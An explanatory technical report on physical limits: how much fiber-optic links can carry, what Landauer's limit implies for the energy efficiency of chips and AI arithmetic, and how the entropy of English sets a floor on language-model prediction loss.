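### How much a better receiver could gain

In Fibre Systems' *Harnessing the nonlinear communication regime*, Polina Bayvel of University College London called "nonlinear Shannon capacity" a misnomer because engineers can undo much of the Kerr noise. In digital backpropagation, the receiver measures the arriving wave, and a processor runs the equation for light in the fiber backwards to work out what the transmitter sent. Amplifier noise limits this correction because it is unpredictable and also interacts with the signal through the Kerr effect. A receiver that measures only its own channel also cannot undo the disturbance from other channels.

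The practical gains have been small. In *Fiber Nonlinearity Mitigation in Coherent Optical Systems*, Civelli, Cellini and colleagues (2025) simulated a 3,000-kilometer link with five channels. Choosing sequences of symbols that suffer less from the Kerr effect gained about 0.1 bits per second per hertz. Another method gained 0.15, but that advantage vanished once the receiver corrected for drift in the lasers' phase, as real receivers must. Backpropagation helped every signal format they tried but took up to about 1,000 multiplications per symbol.

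Alex Alvarado of Eindhoven University of Technology told Fibre Systems that this computation needs far more power than the extra light it lets engineers put into the fiber. Even so, he thought systems designed for strong Kerr effects from the start could double data rates. In 2015, Ellis and colleagues similarly estimated that compensation could halve the number of fibers a busy network needs.

A much larger gain is unlikely, even if the upper bound is the true capacity. A few tens of watts will destroy telecom fiber. At 1 milliwatt per polarization, 100 channels like the one in the example, each using two polarizations, carry a total of 0.2 watts. Raising the total to 30 watts would allow at most 12.9 bits per second per hertz in each polarization, about two and a half times the conventional peak of 5.1. The theoretical dispute is therefore over a factor of two or three, less than engineers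 have already gained by using more of the spectrum.

### Wider bands

In June 2026, an international team led by Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology sent 450 terabits per second through 39 kilometers of installed fiber in London, according to *每秒450太比特，都市环境光纤数据传输速率创下新纪录* (张, 2026). The previous records, 402 terabits per second in 2024 and 430 in 2025, were set on laboratory fiber, which has fewer joints and repairs. The team used 1,273 wavelengths across 42.4 terahertz, more than four times the width of the usual commercial bands.

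This raises the capacity of each fiber, almost entirely by using more bandwidth. The London link carried about 10.6 bits per second per hertz, hardly more than the 10 implied by the commercial ceiling. The route was also short, and a longer one would carry less.

Bandwidth is also limited. Mitra and Stark put the range of wavelengths that glass carries well at about 50 terahertz, and the London team used 85 percent of that. The edges of the range are harder to use. *The Gaussian Noise Model in the Presence of Inter-channel Stimulated Raman Scattering* (2018) explains that amplifier noise and Kerr noise both vary with wavelength, so the best power differs from channel to channel.

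An operator that uses wider bands doesn't have to pay to replace cables, which can be the largest expense. But wider bands require new amplifiers and more transmitters and receivers, so the energy used per bit probably doesn't fall much.

### More cores, modes and fibers

A multicore fiber has several cores that carry light in one strand of glass. In October 2026, the Chinese laboratory and its partners reported sending 3.2 petabits (3,200 terabits) per second through 10.3 kilometers of 24-core fiber, counting both directions. The same team had set the previous record of 2.5 petabits per second in March, according to 柯 (2026), in *我国再次刷新光通信传输领域世界纪录*. The new figure is 32 times the ceiling for a commercial fiber, but a factor of 24 comes from the number of cores. Each core carried about 133 terabits per second, less than a third of what the London team sent through a single core.

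Multimode fiber instead has a single wide core that light can travel through in several patterns, called modes, each carrying its own data. The modes mix as they travel, and the receiver has to separate them with the same kind of processing that a radio with several antennas uses.

Both designs raise the capacity of a strand by adding parallel paths, without raising the limit on each path. They save space in crowded ducts and data centers. It is less clear whether they save money, because they need new connectors, splices and amplifiers. Ellis and colleagues expected amplifying and processing the signals in multimode fiber to take about as much power as it would in separate fibers. Amplifiers that serve many cores at once could lower the cost of each path.

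Parallel paths make growth expensive. Kramer pointed out in his lecture that if cost rises in proportion to data rate, a customer who wants ten times the speed pays ten times as much. Earlier generations of equipment avoided this. Ellis told Communications of the ACM that each one quadrupled performance while only doubling energy use.

Submarine cables are an exception, because adding fibers can reduce the energy per bit. Their seabed amplifiers get electricity from the shore through the cable, so power is scarce. In the worked example, one fiber at 1 milliwatt carries 5.10 bits per second per hertz. Splitting the same optical power between two fibers gives 2 × 4.62, or 9.24, and splitting it among four gives almost 15, nearly three times as much as one fiber. The total rises because each fiber operates at a lower power, where extra power adds the most data and Kerr noise is negligible.

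Cable designers have followed this reasoning. Google's Dunant cable between the United States and France, in service since 2021, has 12 pairs of fibers, with one fiber per direction in each pair. Earlier cables usually had six or eight pairs. The extra fibers add little to the cost of laying a cable across an ocean, but every pair needs its own amplifiers and its own equipment on land.

### Hollow-core fiber

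Hollow-core fiber nearly eliminates the Kerr effect by guiding light through air, inside a ring of thin glass tubes. In *When Less is More*, Tornatore (2026) puts its nonlinearity at between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of ordinary fiber's. Light also travels faster in air than in glass, which cuts the delay by 30 percent.

In the Gaussian-noise model, η is proportional to the square of the nonlinearity, so a thousandfold reduction in nonlinearity lowers η by a factor of a million. The best power and the highest SNR are both inversely proportional to the cube root of η, so each rises a hundredfold. In the example, capacity per polarization would rise from 5.1 to 11.7 bits per second per hertz, a factor of 2.3. David Richardson, a fiber researcher at the University of Southampton, gave a similar estimate of "maybe" a factor of three. Reaching the capacity in the example would require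 powerful amplifiers to supply 100 milliwatts in each polarization of every channel, or 20 watts for 100 channels.

When Richardson gave that estimate, around 2016, hollow-core fibers weakened light ten times as fast as ordinary glass fiber did, and he placed the type he was discussing in "the dim and distant future." A newer design has reached 0.05 to 0.1 decibels per kilometer, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary fiber. Over 200 kilometers, ordinary fiber transmits 0.01% of the light, while hollow-core fiber at 0.1 decibels per kilometer transmits 1%.

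Recent trials have taken advantage of this. In June 2026, *China’s hollow-core fiber trial pushes 51.3 Tb/s over 128 miles* (Uko, 2026) reported a link that carried 51.3 terabits per second over about 206 kilometers without regenerating the signal. The fiber maker YOFC ran the trial with China Telecom and an equipment company, at 1.2 terabits per second on each wavelength, according to TechNews' *中國「中空光纖」技術再突破！實現 206.5 公里、無中繼傳輸 51.3 Tb/s 新紀錄* (2026). In November, TechRadar's *Chinese researchers send world-record bidirectional data transmission over 626 miles* reported 64 terabits per second over about 1,000 kilometers, counting both directions. Both rates are below the 100-terabit ceiling for ordinary commercial fiber, so these are results for distance more than capacity.

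Hollow-core fiber could also reduce the energy per bit. In Tornatore's simulations, combining it with high-power amplifiers cut a national network's power per terabit by up to 60 percent. Using the same hollow-core fiber in both directions cut power per terabit by up to 28 percent and let the network carry up to 70 percent more traffic, with 40 to 60 percent of its links replaced. These figures are best cases from network models and leave out the price of the fiber.

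Price and production are now the main obstacles. *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) describes a hollow-core link between data centers run by the Hong Kong operator HKT. It also cites analysts at CRU Group who think large-scale use is still years away because of high costs, limited production and a lack of supporting equipment.

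## The minimum energy of computation and Landauer's limit

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature (300 kelvin) releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived this limit from the second law of thermodynamics in 1961. By a simple conversion, AI chips use a few million times the limit's energy per arithmetic operation, and ordinary chip technology will probably stop improving long before it reaches the limit. The limit applies only to erasing information, which in principle a computer rarely has to do.

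### Erasing a bit in a one-particle box

The simplest memory is a box with a single gas particle inside and a removable wall down the middle. The particle stores a 0 if it is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means moving the particle to the left half by a procedure that works the same way wherever the particle starts.

One method is to take out the wall, so that the particle wanders through the whole box, and then push a piston slowly in from the right until only the left half remains. The particle keeps bouncing off the piston and resists it, as a gas would. A gas of one particle in a volume V has an average pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from the full box to half of it, gives

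work = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2.

The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which hasn't changed, so all of this work ends up as heat in the surroundings.

No other method does better on average. An unknown bit has two possible states and an erased bit has one, so erasure lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. The second law requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy. Absorbing heat Q raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. The minimum is lower for a partly predictable bit. If a bit is 0 in 90 percent of cases, its entropy is 0.47 bits, the same as the bent coin's, and the minimum is 0.47 kT ln 2.

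If erasing a bit took less energy than Landauer's limit, a perpetual motion machine would be possible. The physicist Leo Szilard imagined running the box in reverse. Someone who knows which half the particle is in can put a piston in the empty half and let the particle push it back, turning kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) recounts that Szilard knew something in the cycle had to offset this work but didn't specify what. Decades later, physicists settled on the explanation that the engine has to erase its record of where the particle was before it can start again, which takes at least as much work as it has just gained.

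### Testing the limit

A single erasure releases far too little heat to measure directly, and the limit went untested for half a century. Physicists then learned to calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces acting on it, as *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explains. Bérut, Petrosyan, Ciliberto and their colleagues published the first test in 2012, and the three gave a full account of it in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015).

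Their memory was a silica bead 2 micrometers across, floating in water. A laser switched rapidly between two spots about 1 micrometer apart and held the bead near one or the other, which stood for 0 and 1. At high laser power, the bead would have taken about 50 minutes to hop across by chance. To erase the bit, the team lowered the power, moved the water so that it dragged the bead toward the 0 side, and raised the power again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each speed. The average heat followed the formula

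heat = kT (ln 2 + 8.15/t),

where t is the time in seconds spent dragging the bead. That is about 2.3 kT for a 5-second erasure and 1.0 kT for a 30-second one. When the team let the fit choose the constant as well, it came out at 0.72, close to ln 2, which is 0.693. Individual erasures sometimes released less heat than the limit, or even absorbed some, because random kicks from the water happened to push the bead the right way. The limit applies only to the average.

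The experiment had weaknesses. The bead went to the wrong side in up to 5 percent of trials, and Bérut and colleagues left those trials out of their average. They also didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which was about 10 percent of the limit in simulations. The 2014 test gave better control by using a feedback trap, in which a computer tracks the particle and applies the forces that a chosen energy landscape would exert on it. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) reports a test on nanomagnets, which are closer to real memory devices. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test on a single atom, and *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024) extends the idea to clouds of ultracold atoms.

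One apparent exception to the limit is an asymmetric bit, in which one state gives the particle more room than the other. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment in which erasing such a bit took less work than kT ln 2. This doesn't break the second law, because moving the particle to the roomier state raises its entropy, which offsets part of the decrease from erasure.

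### The costs of speed and cold

In the bead experiment, the extra heat was inversely proportional to the time taken. *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020) derives the same relation for the best possible erasure. The amount of extra heat depends on how quickly the memory can move between its two states, so small, fast memories release much less of it than a bead in water when erased in the same time.

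Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny beam that vibrates 1,090 times a second in air. Slow erasures came within 1 percent of Landauer's limit. At a given speed, the extra work above the limit was about 2,000 times smaller than for the bead, so an erasure lasting a hundredth of a second took only about 1.1 kT. In erasures shorter than about 2 thousandths of a second, heat had no time to escape and the memory warmed up. This warming raises the minimum work for a memory with very little friction by 44 percent, from kT ln 2 to kT, according to *Adiabatic computing for optimal thermodynamic efficiency of information processing* (2023). Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to control these fast erasures, which cut the work to a quarter of what their simple method needed.

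Slowing down doesn't help ordinary computer memory in the same way. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements on real memory cells in which heat increased in proportion to the time taken. This is probably because the cells draw current whenever they are on.

Cooling the computer lowers kT, but it can't save energy overall. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that switches using an estimated five times the limit at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C), where the limit is 75 times lower than at room temperature. But by Carnot's formula, even a perfect refrigerator uses 74 joules to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300, so the total is 75 joules, which cancels the saving. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference*, proves that cooling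 gives no overall saving at any temperature. With perfect refrigeration, the bit would therefore use five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators use more, which greatly reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

### From bits to AI arithmetic

At the limit, one joule can erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Comparing this with AI chips requires an assumption about how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, assumes about 10 for 8-bit numbers. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, so 8 bits are lost, and Forethought adds a couple for intermediate steps. That gives a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought estimated that chips in March 2025 performed about 10¹³ operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude below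 that maximum.

Forethought didn't give a precision for the 10¹³ figure, though chips perform more operations per joule at lower precision. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. With the H100's 8-bit figure of 2.8 × 10¹², the gap is 7.0 orders of magnitude. The energy efficiency of AI chips has historically doubled about every 2.7 years. If that pace has continued, a 2026 chip should perform about 8 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, for a gap of 6.6 orders. Forethought's result is therefore about right, and a factor of two or three in the chip's efficiency hardly changes it.

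The assumption of 10 erasures matters far more. A conventional chip computes a product through many small logic gates, and most of them discard information. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that a 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 transistors to switch. The work of multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so an 8-bit operation would need about four times as many. If each switch erases one bit, which is a simplification, the results for a 2026 chip are:

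| Assumed circuit | Erasures per 8-bit operation | Most operations per joule | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards only what the answer leaves out | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 4 million times |
| Very lean multiplier | 120 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 360,000 times |
| Multiplier with control circuits | 12,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3,600 times |

Ten erasures could also be too many. The basic step in a neural network multiplies an input by a weight, one of the model's stored numbers, and adds the result to a running total. If the computer keeps the input and the weight, it can undo the step by subtracting the same product, so the step erases no information apart from rounding. Forethought's figure is a reasonable estimate for efficient conventional logic, but not a physical minimum for arithmetic.

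### Why conventional chips should stop sooner

Nearly all chips use CMOS technology, in which transistors act as switches that charge and discharge very short wires. Several practical requirements keep the chips' energy use far above Landauer's limit.

To switch reliably, a transistor needs an energy barrier well above Landauer's limit of kT ln 2. Heat makes electrons jump over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT), so a barrier of only kT ln 2 would make the transistor wrong half the time. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, keeping errors below one a second requires a barrier of about 44 kT, or 64 times Landauer's limit. Cutting errors to one a year raises that by only about 40 percent, because the error probability falls exponentially as the barrier rises. A conventional chip dissipates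 the barrier's whole energy as heat each time a transistor switches.

Wires cost more still. Charging a wire and discharging it again wastes

energy = CV²,

where C is the capacitance, which measures how much charge the wire holds per volt, and V is the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimated that the H100 has about 240 nanometers of wire per transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging that much wire wastes about 8,000 times Landauer's limit. Capacitance per centimeter has hardly changed in 15 years, and better insulation between wires could reduce it by at most a factor of about four.

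Lowering the voltage is more promising because the energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the waste by a factor of 49. But at room temperature, a 0.06-volt change in voltage changes a transistor's current by at most a factor of ten. So at the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, which makes it a poor switch. Circuits also run more slowly at low voltage, which gives current more time to leak through switched-off transistors. For one multiplier circuit, total energy was lowest at about 0.2 volts.

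Newer transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel greatly reduce leakage, which once looked like a serious obstacle. A chip the size of the H100 would leak only about 0.01 watts in total with these transistors, compared with about 520 watts with an older type. Ho and colleagues could therefore ignore leakage at all but the lowest voltages.

Moving data uses the most energy. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5, so fetching one 16-bit number uses as much energy as about 530 operations. Training uses additional energy because the computer must also write updated weights, and large models don't fit in the memory nearest the processor. In *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory*, Chen, Leugering and colleagues (2024) propose memory that is easy to change early in training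 and becomes more stable later. They project that this could cut the energy needed to train a model with 10¹⁵ parameters by six to seven orders of magnitude. That would mean at least 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about the same as Forethought's maximum, so the projection is better read as a theoretical bound than as a forecast for a complete machine.

### How much room conventional chips have left

Ho and colleagues combined these costs into an estimate for the best possible CMOS chip, using 4-bit arithmetic. The energy per operation is the heat per switch times the number of switches, plus CV² for every wire charged. They gave each quantity a range:

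| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches per operation, and wires charged | 30 | 3,000 |
| Capacitance per meter of wire (farads) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average length of each wire (nanometers) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the middle of these ranges, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times, and the typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They converted this to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, and they summarize the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

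The conversion between precisions is a weak point. They assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, as it would in a simple multiplier. But in Nvidia's chips, each halving of precision has typically doubled the speed, which implies a factor of only four. If the best possible chip followed that pattern too, the room for improvement would be about 830-fold instead of 207-fold. The estimate also leaves out most of the energy needed to fetch data from memory, because the wire lengths represent only the arithmetic unit. Including that energy would reduce the room for improvement.

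At one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years from the H100's introduction, until the early 2040s. If chips have kept to that pace since 2022, about 70-fold remains. Manufacturing alone has brought slower gains. In June 2026, IBM announced a chip technology that stacks transistors vertically and is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the one it released in 2021, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026). A doubling every 2.7 years would have given a 260 percent gain over the same five years. IBM expects the technology could reach the market within another five. Stacking packs transistors closer together, which should shorten wires, so its gains fall within the limits Ho and colleagues calculated.

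### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasure, so a computer that never erases anything can avoid it. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, erases information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, leaves two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

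A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy that the method saved. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, found that a computer could avoid this erasure by copying the answer and then running the whole calculation backward, which returns the memory to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires extra memory to store the intermediate results.

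Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit also recovers the charge on its wires. If the voltage rises gradually over a time t, charging a wire with resistance R wastes about

energy = CV² × RC/t,

so taking ten times as long wastes a tenth as much. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment that moved charge through a resistor without erasing any information and used much less than kT ln 2.

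At recent prices, the extra chips needed to make up for the lost speed would cost more than the electricity saved. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Suppose a reversible version cost the same and used a tenth of the energy per operation, but ran ten times more slowly. A buyer would need ten chips to do the same work, spending an extra $270,000 to save $2,700. Reversible chips would have to be far cheaper, or electricity far more expensive, before they saved money. They could be useful sooner where heat is hard to remove.

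Reversible computing is still at an early stage. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review covered the work of Hannah Earley and the company Vaire Computing on chips that recycle energy instead of releasing it as heat, according to Newsroom America.

### Why real computations cost more than the limit

Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers." A process can reach the limit only if its designer is free to use any physical procedure at any speed. Stochastic thermodynamics, the study of small systems far from equilibrium, shows that almost any restriction on the procedure increases the energy required.

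Designing an eraser for the wrong inputs also wastes energy. An eraser tuned for bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 uses kT ln 2 on each. If 90 percent of the bits are actually 0, the limit is only 0.47 kT ln 2, and the eraser wastes the other 0.53. The waste is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and expected probabilities, which also measures the loss to a forecaster with wrong beliefs about a coin. Similarly, two bits that always match contain only one bit of information, but a chip that erases them separately uses enough energy to erase two.

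Some of this waste is unavoidable in clocked digital chips. They repeat the same physical process in every cycle, but the probabilities of their internal states change as the calculation proceeds, and no single process can be ideal for every set of probabilities.

Precision also requires energy. In a system running steadily, the energy used is at least 2kT times the square of the average current, divided by the current's variance. A current that varies by 1 percent therefore takes at least 20,000 kT. This formula doesn't cover every kind of circuit, but it shows how quickly the energy needed for precision can exceed kT ln 2.

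Logical reversibility matters less to energy use than it might appear. Wolpert and colleagues stress that a logically irreversible step, such as erasure, can be thermodynamically reversible if it happens slowly enough, because the surroundings gain exactly as much entropy as the memory loses. A chip can also waste a great deal of energy on a calculation that erases nothing. They add that a reversible computer must still use energy to replace its old input with a new one.

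Living cells can compute near Landauer's limit. Ribosomes, which translate genetic code into proteins, operate within about a factor of ten of it. In today's chips, the energy wasted through mismatched probabilities is tiny compared with the energy used to charge wires. It would matter only if engineers removed most of the other energy losses.

### A limit for neural networks

Tkachenko used Landauer's limit to calculate the least energy a neural network needs to process an input. Most of the work is multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results. These steps are linear, and light passing through a suitable piece of glass, for example, can perform linear operations with almost no energy loss. The network also has to decide which of its artificial neurons are active. A common rule, called ReLU, passes positive totals on and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron's on-or-off state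 is a bit, and changing it overwrites the old one. This gives

minimum energy = 2kT ln 2 × f × N,

where N is the number of neurons and f is the fraction that switch from on to off between one input and the next. The factor of 2 assumes that as many switch on as off.

The difference from an ordinary count of operations is very large. Suppose a network has a million neurons, each with 10,000 weights, and f is 10 percent. It performs about 20 billion operations per input.

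| Basis | Energy per input (joules) |
|---|---|
| 2026 chip at 8 bits, estimated | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Forethought's 10 erasures per operation | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Tkachenko's formula | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Tkachenko's minimum is about a million times lower than the one based on Forethought's assumption, because it depends on the number of neurons rather than the number of weights. It is probably far below what any practical machine could reach. It leaves out the energy needed to keep analog signals precise, and it counts one bit per neuron even though replacing a negative total with zero also discards how negative it was. Many current models also use rules other than ReLU. But the formula does show that Landauer's limit doesn't imply a fixed amount of energy per multiplication.

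### Energy per operation and total computation

Total computation is the energy available multiplied by the number of operations per joule, and Landauer's limit restricts only the operations per joule. Ho and colleagues calculated that the energy the world used in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, could power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations on the best CMOS chips. That is roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

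Forethought made rough estimates of how far each source of AI progress could go, setting aside regulation, cost and other human constraints.

| Source of progress | Room, in orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology | about 6 (2 with conventional chips) | Landauer's limit and 10 erasures per operation |
| Chip production on Earth | about 5 | 100 times AI's share of electricity, 3,000 times the energy supply |
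| Chip production in space | a further 9 | All the energy the sun emits |
| Software | about 12, possibly more | Comparison with human learning |

Only the chip technology estimate uses Landauer's limit, and the table of erasures above shows how much that estimate depends on the type of circuit. Reversible computing could push it beyond 6. The estimate for production on Earth assumes that solar panels cover much of the planet, which is physically possible but little guide to what anyone would choose to build.

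The software estimate has the weakest basis. Forethought put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations and guessed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would need 10²⁹. If operations in chips and brains were equally useful, software would be at least five orders of magnitude from its limit. Forethought then added four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. The figure of 12 is the midpoint of the resulting range. Both the comparison between chips and brains and the size of the addition are guesses.

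Better software gets more out of each operation, which is one reason AI prices have fallen much faster than chips have improved. Some calculations, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, have a proven minimum number of steps. Nobody has derived such a minimum for training a capable AI model. Landauer's limit can't provide one, because it applies equally to operations that improve the model and operations that accomplish nothing.

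## The entropy of text and the floor under language-model loss

No language model can reach a prediction loss of zero, because most text can continue in more than one way. A good predictor can be nearly certain of the next word after "The capital of France is", but even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over many words after "She opened the door and saw". If half of all tokens were certain and the other half were a choice among ten equally likely options, the lowest possible loss would be ½ × ln 10, or about 1.15 nats per token.

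The real minimum for English is unknown. Experiments with human guessers put the entropy at roughly 1 bit per character, and large language models have gone below 0.6 on some collections of text. Scaling laws provide another estimate, but the minimums from two fits to largely the same experiments differ by more than 7 percent.

### Guessing the next letter

Shannon's first estimates came from counting letters. If the 26 letters and the space are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits per character. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.03 bits, knowing the previous letter to 3.32, and knowing the previous two to about 3.1. Nobody had tables for longer sequences, so Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* used a person as the predictor, because anyone who speaks English knows a great deal about its statistics.

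Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. The list of guess counts contains all the information in the passage, because someone who would make exactly the same guesses could use the counts to reconstruct the text. The entropy of the text therefore can't exceed the entropy of the counts, which is low because most of them are 1.

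The counts also give a lower bound. Suppose the first guess is right 80 percent of the time and the second is right the other 20 percent. Every letter might be an 80–20 choice, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or 60 percent of the letters might be certain and the other 40 percent a coin toss, which gives the same counts but an average of 0.4 bits. No text that fits the counts can have a lower entropy than this, so 0.4 bits is the lower bound.

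Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a subject guess the next letter in 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When she knew the preceding 100 letters, her first guess was right 80 times out of 100. From her guesses, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. He warned that the samples were small and that entropy over longer stretches would depend more on the type of text.

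Shannon's experiment apparently had only one subject, his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019). Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated it online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, with about 70 characters of context. Extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22 bits. They also found that small samples tend to make estimates too low, which casts doubt on Shannon's figures. Their own estimate could also be too low, because they couldn't stop people from looking up the sentences.

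### Betting on the next letter

Guess counts reveal which letter a person thinks most likely, but not how confident the person is. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet. At each letter, the subject divided an imaginary fortune among the 27 symbols and received 27 times the stake on the correct one. If a fortune of 1 grows to S after n letters, then

estimated entropy = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S.

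A bettor who always put half their money on the correct letter would multiply it by 13.5 each time, giving an estimate of 4.75 − 3.75, or 1 bit per character. Worse bettors end up with less money, so their estimates are higher. In the long run, no bettor's estimate can be below the true entropy.

Bets by twelve people on the Jefferson biography gave estimates from 1.29 to 1.90 bits, and pooling bets gave about 1.25. Bets by two others on a psychology book gave 1.26 and 1.30. The method is demanding because every letter requires 27 decisions. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants quit.

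### Compression by language models

A language model does the same job as Cover and King's bettors, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Compression software can store a token that had probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so the size of the compressed file measures the model's prediction loss. A second copy of the model can restore the text, as Shannon's twin could. The conversion is

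bits per character = nats per token / (ln 2 × characters per token).

*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) lists several results in bits per byte. One byte of English text is about one character. The table also includes an earlier result, from 1992.

| Predictor or compressor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common file compressor | Wikipedia | 2.58 |
| Statistics of three-word sequences, 1992 | Brown Corpus, a mixed sample of English | 1.75 |
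| Small neural network | Wikipedia | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion parameters | Excerpts from the Pile, a large mixed collection | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | Excerpts from the Pile | 0.54 |

These texts differ in difficulty, so the table overstates or understates some of the progress. The large models may also have been trained on some of the Pile, in which case part of their success is memorization. Their results are slightly below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits, but they don't contradict it, because his bound was for 100 letters of context in one biography and the models can use much more context.

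### Does the entropy level off?

The next character in a text becomes easier to predict as the preceding context gets longer. The entropy rate is the value that the entropy per character approaches as the context grows without limit. Shannon's results seemed to level off at around 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg argued in 1990 that they fitted equally well with the entropy per character halving each time the context quadruples. If that continued forever, the entropy rate would be zero.

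Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, the models' results were within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context and still falling at about 10,000. Part of this decline occurred because the models could predict a growing share of tokens with near certainty. Results for Wikipedia articles declined similarly. Poetry was much harder to predict, and its results seemed to level off.

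The decline was far slower than Hilberg's pattern, but results at finite lengths can't show whether it leads to zero or to some small positive value. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for the slow decline, in which a predictor gradually works out the rules particular to the text it is reading.

A model's minimum prediction loss therefore depends on how much text it can use for each prediction. The minimum is lower with a whole book than with a single page.

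### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known estimate of irreducible loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

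L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the prediction loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues wrote "should correspond to the entropy of natural text." The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

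Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token.

The reducible loss is 0.25 nats, or 13 percent of the total. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, it falls by about half, to 0.12 nats, but the total falls by only 6 percent, to 1.81. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so this improvement requires 100 times as much computation.

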